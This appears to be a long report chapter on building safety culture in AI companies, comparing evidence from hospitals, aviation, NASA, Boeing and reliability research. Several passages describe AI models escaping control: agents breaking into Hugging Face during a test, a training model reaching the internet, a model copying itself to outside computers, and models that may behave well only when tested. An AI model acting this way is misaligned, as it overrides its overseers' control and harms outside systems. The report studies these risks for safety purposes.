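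Safety climate also improved in Michigan's units during the programme. But given the lesson from Beus and colleagues, the better climate may have been as much a result of the drop in infections as a cause of it, because staff who see fewer infected patients may think better of their unit.

### Training people to speak up

Courses on speaking up try to change behaviour more directly. A typical course explains why people stay silent, teaches wording for raising a concern, and lets people practise. Most researchers have measured only what participants think afterwards, rather than what they do or whether harm decreases.

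O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up among health workers. The results were mixed, and the studies relied heavily on surveys. Participants who have just been taught to speak up know which survey answers the researchers hope to see.

Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested behaviour by randomly assigning 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, each anaesthetist had chances to challenge a colleague's questionable decision. Those who had already attended the workshop did not speak up noticeably more than the others. A single workshop is a small intervention, and the study could have missed a modest effect. But the result suggests that knowing what to say isn't enough, especially when the person being challenged hasn't been trained to listen.

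Airlines have been training whole crews for longer. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, dealing with a landing gear problem until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite information and junior crew to keep speaking up until they are heard. Crews practise this in simulators and return to it in later training.

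Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, and it tended to improve their attitudes and their behaviour in simulators or on flights. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. Neither review could establish that the training had reduced accidents.

It is hard to tell from accident records whether training works, mostly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an airline can expect one serious accident every four years, and training halves the risk. The airline's chance of having no serious accident in the next four years is 37 per cent without the training and 61 per cent with it. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that the training worked. Comparing many airlines over decades creates another problem, because aircraft also gained better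 warning systems over that time, which could explain a fall in accidents.

Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme that trained surgical teams in methods from aviation, including checklists and briefings before operations. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in a year at 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not. The department hadn't assigned hospitals at random, so the trained hospitals may have differed in other ways. As in Michigan, the training also came with practical tools, so a change in culture may not explain the whole difference. An AI company could adapt the approach by requiring evaluators and launch managers to hold a short briefing before each release, in which the most junior person describes anything that looked odd.

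### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia accident investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, so NASA tried to change its culture as well as its structure. In 2004 it hired Behavioral Science Technology, a consulting company, which surveyed staff across the agency. People respected their colleagues and valued safety, but many weren't comfortable raising concerns with management. The consultants spent about five months coaching managers and training staff at selected sites, then repeated the survey there and found that scores had improved.

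This result is weak evidence of a lasting change. NASA chose the sites, managers knew that a second survey was coming, and the whole agency was trying to recover from the deaths of seven astronauts. NASA ended the contract early, in 2005, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement would have lasted or spread.

The shuttle returned to flight that July, and another large piece of foam came off the fuel tank but missed the orbiter. A task group that had monitored NASA's preparations found that the agency had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations required before flight. Although the survey scores had risen by then, seven of the group's members added a separate statement criticising NASA's leaders and describing cultural problems that had persisted after the accident.

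NASA did later handle dissent more openly, for example before Discovery's flight in 2006. In August 2024 it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts because it was unsure about the thrusters. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, connected the decision to the loss of Challenger and Columbia. But it is hard to attribute this openness to five months of coaching two decades earlier, because new leaders, the memory of the two disasters and the independent engineers NASA appointed after Columbia could also explain it.

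### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing had survey evidence that employees perceived undue pressure before the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2016 it surveyed employees who checked aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. A US House of Representatives committee later reported that 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

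Unlike the Snorre A survey, the Boeing survey contained a warning. The results didn't mention the software, and nobody could have predicted the crashes from them, but Boeing had reason to ask what the pressure was about. Even an accurate survey doesn't improve safety if the people who read the results keep to the schedule anyway.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing created a board committee on safety, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and expanded Speak Up, an internal reporting system. Congress ordered an independent panel to examine the results. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and several surveys. In February 2024, it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees couldn't explain what the company was doing to improve the culture, and Boeing's safety procedures were complicated and kept changing.

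The panel also found that Boeing had changed the reporting lines of employees who do work for the FAA, which reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. But managers could still influence these employees' pay and their chances of being laid off, so they could still retaliate. Five years after the crashes, some employees still hesitated to report concerns for fear of retaliation.

The panel had done most of its work before January 2024, when a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at the factory had removed the plug's four bolts and never replaced them. Nobody had recorded the plug's removal, so later inspectors had no reason to look for the bolts. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

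Boeing said that reports through its Speak Up system rose by more than 500 per cent in early 2024 compared with a year earlier. Like other counts of reports, this increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many defects employees noticed. It may have happened just because managers told everyone to use the system.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, the months around the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who was acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague thought it didn't meet the standards. The colleague's objection reached the regulator, which is somewhat encouraging. By October 2025 the FAA was confident enough in Boeing's production to let it build more aircraft each month.

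Boeing is the most discouraging of these cases because it had strong reasons to change and still had serious problems years after it had lost billions of dollars, faced prosecutors and replaced its chief executive. But nobody knows how many defects it would have missed without the changes. Parts of an organisation of about 170,000 people may also change at different speeds. The engineers who design an aircraft's software may speak up more readily while factory workers still don't record the bolts they remove.

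### Blameless reviews in software

Many software companies have adopted blameless reviews, partly because engineers at Etsy and Google recommended them. Those engineers explained how to run a review and gave examples of mistakes that people admitted, but they rarely compared teams that used blameless reviews with similar teams that didn't.

The evidence for discussing past performance in general is better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs, in which teams or individuals review what happened and what to change, improved performance by roughly 25 per cent on average. The studies covered groups such as flight crews and students, and mostly measured task performance. They don't show how much of the benefit depended on avoiding blame, or whether companies that hold debriefs have fewer disasters.

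DORA, the research programme on software teams, has tried to measure culture directly by turning Westrum's description of generative organisations into survey statements, for example that people aren't punished for bringing bad news. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams that agreed more with these statements also delivered software better. The researchers measured delivery by how often a team released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how many changes caused failures, and how quickly the team recovered.

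The surveys' main problems remain despite the sample of more than 23,000 responses. People chose whether to take part, and the same person usually described both the culture and the performance. A team that has just had a successful year may remember its managers as good listeners. Each person responded only once, so the surveys can't show whether the culture or the success came first.

Two of the four measures reward speed, which is reasonable for a team that can undo a bad change in minutes. An AI company could score well on all four and still release a dangerous model, because none of them covers irreversible harm. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update would count as a fairly good recovery by these measures.

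### Which changes have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence comes from programmes that gave people specific tasks as well as encouragement:

| Intervention | Attitudes | Behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's infection programme and its successors | Survey scores rose | Staff adopted new routines | Fewer infections, including in a randomised trial |
| Courses on speaking up | Mixed results | No clear improvement in one randomised trial | No good evidence |
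| Crew resource management | Improved | Improved in simulators and on flights | Accidents too rare to tell |
| Surgical team training | Not the main measure | Teams introduced briefings and checklists | Fewer deaths, but hospitals weren't assigned at random |
| NASA's culture programme | Scores rose within months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Debriefs and blameless reviews | Little controlled evidence | Debriefs improved performance | No good evidence on serious accidents |

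No AI company appears to have published a controlled test of any of these measures. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts and Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments may well have improved safety, but each company changed several things at once without a comparison group, as NASA and Boeing did. Nvidia mentions safety drills in its framework, and xAI mentions a possible employee survey in its own, but neither has published results.

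A company with 20 evaluation teams could fairly easily test whether holding a briefing before each release increases fault reporting. It would randomly choose ten teams to start holding the briefings. Every month for six months, an auditor would plant a harmless fault in each team's logs, such as a tool that times out early, and remove it before anyone used the results. Each group would then have 60 planted faults. If the teams with briefings reported 30 of them and the others reported 18, the briefings probably raised the reporting rate from 30 to 50 per cent. The result would be less certain than if the 120 faults had been spread across 120 teams, because a single careful team could account for several of the reports, but the company would learn something useful without waiting for an accident.

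The company should tell staff beforehand that it will sometimes plant faults and that nobody's pay depends on finding them. Otherwise the test could damage the trust it is meant to measure. The auditor could also trace the 48 reports to see how many reached the people who decide on a release, and whether the evaluators who sent them got an answer.

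## Whether lessons from aviation and nuclear power transfer to AI companies

Planting faults is a safe way to learn, because the auditor removes them before they can do harm. AI companies learn mostly from real faults, after something has gone wrong. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, he argued that learning this way had become too dangerous, and that AI companies should copy industries such as nuclear power.

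### Robinson's case against trial and error

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In his essay in The Atlantic, he criticises OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment, in which the company fixes problems as they appear. His main objection, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He adds that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

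The first claim is almost true by definition, since a company can't fix problems as they appear unless some problems appear. The second is more important. In 2025 OpenAI's mistake was a chatbot that flattered people, and in 2026 its agents broke into another company. Robinson also cites the September case in which a model in training reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

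Robinson's conclusion depends on whether Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, was right to warn that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. The headlines mostly left out this condition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes Robinson's response to the warning: "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over". Someone who thinks every failure will be repairable could accept Robinson's whole description of OpenAI and still prefer quick repairs.

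In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, a former OpenAI employee calls for two changes. AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields. And before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he holds up nuclear plants and busy airports as examples because they have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which should keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

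### What only use can reveal

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI didn't explain in its reply why it should learn by trial and error.

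The best explanation is that some failures appear only in use. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 2,000 conversations before release have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. If the company then lets a small group of users hold 500,000 conversations, the fault will almost certainly occur, probably about five times. If the company instead released the model to everyone at once, the fault might occur a thousand times in the first 100 million conversations. Somebody still has to recognise the fault, which is harder when users enjoy it, as they did with the flattering update.

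Waiting has dangers too. A company that improved its models privately for three years and then released the result would be taking one large step with little experience of smaller ones. Other people would have had no chance to prepare, for example by fixing software the new model could attack.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear power learned their lessons from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson could answer that AI companies can use those lessons without repeating the disasters, which is true of general lessons such as keeping safety engineers independent of the schedule. But aircraft are also safe because engineers know how metal fatigues and how wings ice up, and no comparable body of knowledge exists for AI models. Presumably this is why Robinson wants new science as well as outside experts.

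The incidents he cites also reveal a gap in the case for iterative deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so releasing the model in careful steps would not have stopped them. The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a safety test. Kroll and colleagues describe how the operators postponed the test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying factories with quotas to meet. The delay left the reactor in a dangerous condition that the late shift didn't recognise. AI companies that want to proceed in small steps need to start well before release.

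### Why learning needs survivable failures

Trial and error works only if the company and everyone else can still try again after an error. If each release carried an independent 1 per cent chance of irreversible harm, the chance of such harm at some point in 12 releases would be 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. OpenAI would say that it learns from each release, while Robinson would say that each model is more dangerous than the last. The table shows how much this matters over 12 releases:

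| Illustrative risk of irreversible harm | Chance that it happens within 12 releases |
|---|---|
| Starts at 1% and falls by a fifth with each new release | 5% |
| Stays at 1% | 11% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a fifth with each new release | 33% |

The disagreement is largely about whether safeguards improve faster than the danger grows. Small failures help engineers prevent a large one only if they resemble it. When an agent takes somebody's password, engineers learn something about agents that might take over a power station. But Robinson worries that a model may recognise an alignment test, behave well in it, and behave differently in use. If so, a company could collect small failures for years and learn little about the large one.

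The company's own record wouldn't settle the question either, just as 24 safe shuttle flights had revealed little about the risk of the next one.

### The organisations that rarely fail

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how high-reliability organisations run dangerous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at an electricity company with a nuclear plant. They found that even the most junior sailor on a flight deck could stop a landing, and that during busy periods authority moved from the person with the highest rank to the person who knew most about the problem.

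In one story from this research, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool. The delay was expensive, but the next day the officers held a ceremony to commend the sailor for his report in front of everyone who might one day lose a tool themselves.

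Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe wrote in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) that such organisations have five habits. They are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise. An AI company with these habits would treat the evaluator's time-outs as a possible sign of a wider fault, even if the model's score looked normal.

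*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) partly supports Robinson. The organisations it describes couldn't learn about their worst hazards by trial and error, because a single error could be catastrophic. They learned from small errors and simulations instead.

But an aircraft carrier's crew gets more practice and faster feedback than an AI company does. The crew may land more than a hundred aircraft on a busy day, and everyone knows within seconds whether a landing went well. An AI company releases a major model every few months, each model differs from the last, and people may not discover an important ability until long after release. The carrier's hazards are also more familiar, since sailors know that a loose tool is dangerous, while an evaluator can't be sure that a strange pattern in the logs means anything. The researchers also chose organisations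 with good records, so they could describe what those organisations had in common but not how many others with the same habits had failed.

The findings transfer better to the repetitive parts of an AI company's work, such as running evaluations, answering alerts and checking that a sandbox is closed. Kroll and colleagues give a precedent from software, the "error budget" that site reliability engineers often use to keep large online services running. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the company stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to explain their decision in a review afterwards.

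An error budget assumes that some failure is acceptable, which is reasonable for website outages. A company could use one for broken testing tools, but it would be hard to justify one for agents breaking into hospitals.

### Complexity, interests and luck

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good habits could make every technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The parts of an interactively complex system affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. When a system is tightly coupled, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

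Three Mile Island was his main example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. This and other readings misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was fairly minor, and few people would have predicted the combination.

In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need the freedom to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled one, everybody needs to follow a central plan at once. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, though aircraft carriers seem to have come close.

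By Perrow's criteria, a chatbot update is loosely coupled, because the company can restore the old version within a day or so. Hundreds of agents sharing a message board inside a company's systems are both complex and more tightly coupled. A model whose weights anyone can download is worse in that the company can't take it back.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses, even though the weapons' safety record had looked like excellent evidence for high reliability theory. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it gave the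 signal for pilots to take off in aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

The alarm was itself a safeguard. Sagan has also argued that adding safeguards can make people less careful, because each person assumes someone else has checked. Robinson's layers of redundancy could have this effect at an AI company. These layers also protect much less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if the company builds both on the same model and they miss the same actions.

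Sagan also worried about conflicting interests. Military units had reasons to hide their errors or blame individuals, since a full account would have embarrassed their commanders. People also disagreed about how much safety mattered when it made the weapons slower to use. A good culture among the crews couldn't resolve that disagreement, just as openness among evaluators can't determine how much a launch date matters to a company's executives.

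It is hard to say which theory Sagan's evidence favours. No near miss led to an accidental nuclear war, so a supporter of high reliability theory could say that the safeguards held and that officers like the one on the runway are part of the system. Sagan would attribute some of the outcome to luck. It is safer for an AI company to assume that luck played a part.

### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both schools confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but parts that all meet their specifications can still cause an accident together. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, was lost in 1999, most likely because its sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and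 its software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines high above the ground. Such sensors are expected to produce these signals, and the software met its written requirements.

The time-outs could lead to a bad release in the same way. The tool stops after 30 seconds, as someone configured it to. The scoring program correctly records that the model didn't finish the attack. The person writing the summary reports the score accurately, and the advisory panel applies the right threshold to it. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, yet the company releases a model that is more dangerous than its staff believe.

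Leveson considers Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can often remove complexity or loosen the coupling between parts. She thinks the high-reliability researchers paid too little attention to design, and that some of the organisations they studied faced simpler and better understood hazards than their theory suggests. Letting local experts decide can also be dangerous when an action that makes sense locally causes trouble elsewhere.

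She proposes treating safety as a problem of control instead. Engineers first decide which losses to prevent and identify the conditions that could lead to them. They then set limits on the whole system and identify who or what enforces each limit and how that person or program would learn of a violation. For a hacking test, one limit might be that no agent can reach a computer outside the test. The company would need to know who checks the connection before each run, what happens if it opens during a run, and whether an agent could alter the alarm.

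This approach suits AI companies because they can use it without predicting exactly why a model might misbehave. Engineers still need to know which dangerous conditions to look for. For example, limiting a model's internet access doesn't stop it from persuading an employee to run its code.

### The cost of waiting

Even a company that accepts all this has to decide how much delay to tolerate, and its incentives differ from the public's. For example, if postponing a launch for three days would cost a company $20 million and avoid a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, the delay would be worth $100 million to society. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would be worth only $10 million to the company. Managers who consider only the company's finances will launch on time, even though the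 benefit to society of waiting would be five times the cost.

Managers with good values may wait anyway. Competition makes this harder, because a company that waits may lose customers, researchers and investors to one that doesn't. Stronger liability would help by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, opposed a slowdown in September and cited the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

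Anthropic's safety framework shows how competition can weaken even a written promise. When the company introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. By 2025 the policy had loosened this commitment by allowing Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. In February 2026 a new version dropped the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

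Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who stopped would lose the ability to do useful research on the leading models. Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

The argument is reasonable for one company on its own. If a rival would release a similar model within weeks, a pause might set Anthropic back a great deal and prevent little harm. But every developer can use the same argument, including the one in the lead. Each can truthfully say that the others won't stop, so none of them stops. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

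Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it still paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in summer 2026. Those pauses were short, though, and covered only part of its work. The old commitment would have mattered most when a pause was expensive, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue without pausing in those cases.

The change also affects employees who want a pause. Under the old policy, they had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now they may also have to argue about how far ahead Anthropic is, which an evaluator is in no position to know.

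A joint slowdown would avoid much of this problem, because no company would fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in September, and Altman backed it. The companies would need a way to check that everyone had slowed down, and an agreement to limit releases may breach competition law.

### Culture is not an operating system

Kroll and colleagues draw a different lesson from older industries. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate. For example, it may let a junior pilot take over from a captain, but whether that helps depends on who has authority and whether the organisation is willing to accept a loss.

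Appointing an official critic is a good test of whether these lessons transfer. The paper cites experiments in which asking one group member to play devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or the others saw it as part of the procedure. A company could give someone the title of chief sceptic and learn nothing, especially if the sceptic can't see the logs or influence the launch.

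Their argument supports deciding in advance which concerns will stop a launch. For example, a company could adopt a rule that a test score doesn't count if more than 5 per cent of the runs ended in unexplained errors. In the evaluator's test, about a fifth of the runs stopped early. Under the rule, the evaluator would only have to report that figure for the launch to wait for a rerun, rather than having four days to persuade several busy people that the time-outs matter.

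Anthropic's pause commitment was also a decision made in advance, but Anthropic withdrew it. Kroll and colleagues expect a company to keep such a commitment when it serves the company's own long-term interests, as preventing data loss does. When safety conflicts with those interests, they think the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulation. They also see some pressure in the job market, because leading AI researchers can move to a company they think takes safety more seriously.

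They disagree with Robinson about the danger. They reject the idea of AI as a disaster in its own right, and think that talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from the harm that present systems do. They also deny that AI is so unusual that it needs an entirely new approach to safety, while Robinson thinks that some of the necessary science doesn't exist yet. Still, they and Robinson both want AI companies to learn from engineers who have worked on dangerous systems, and a company could follow that advice without settling the argument about future systems.

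### Manheim's case for trying anyway

David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, is more hopeful about culture. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), he argues that most other safety measures depend on it. A company that cares about safety can use an audit to find its mistakes, but one that doesn't can reduce the audit to ticking boxes, much as some car makers cheated on emissions tests.

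But he expects such a culture to be hard to build because AI differs from aviation. People in aviation agree that crashes must be avoided, whereas AI researchers disagree about which risks are real. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while many of the harms from AI would be rare, come later, and fall on people the developers never meet. And safety cultures usually grow around routines for familiar hazards, such as a checklist before take-off, which are harder to write for something that has never happened.

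Manheim doesn't expect culture to work alone, though Kroll and colleagues might say he puts too much faith in it, since people who care about safety can still lose every argument about the schedule. He wants audits, risk analysis and attempts to break the models, along with genuine commitment from the industry's leaders. He thinks an audit can help even where the culture is poor, by letting everyone know that safety is lacking.

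His argument suggests that companies should create routines for dangers their staff have not yet experienced. For example, they could run a drill in which an executive announces that a model already in use has been copying itself to outside computers. Staff would have to find every running copy, decide who can switch them off and work out whom to warn. In July, OpenAI found another version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack days after it had stopped using the main one. A drill would show how long such a search takes without a real escape.
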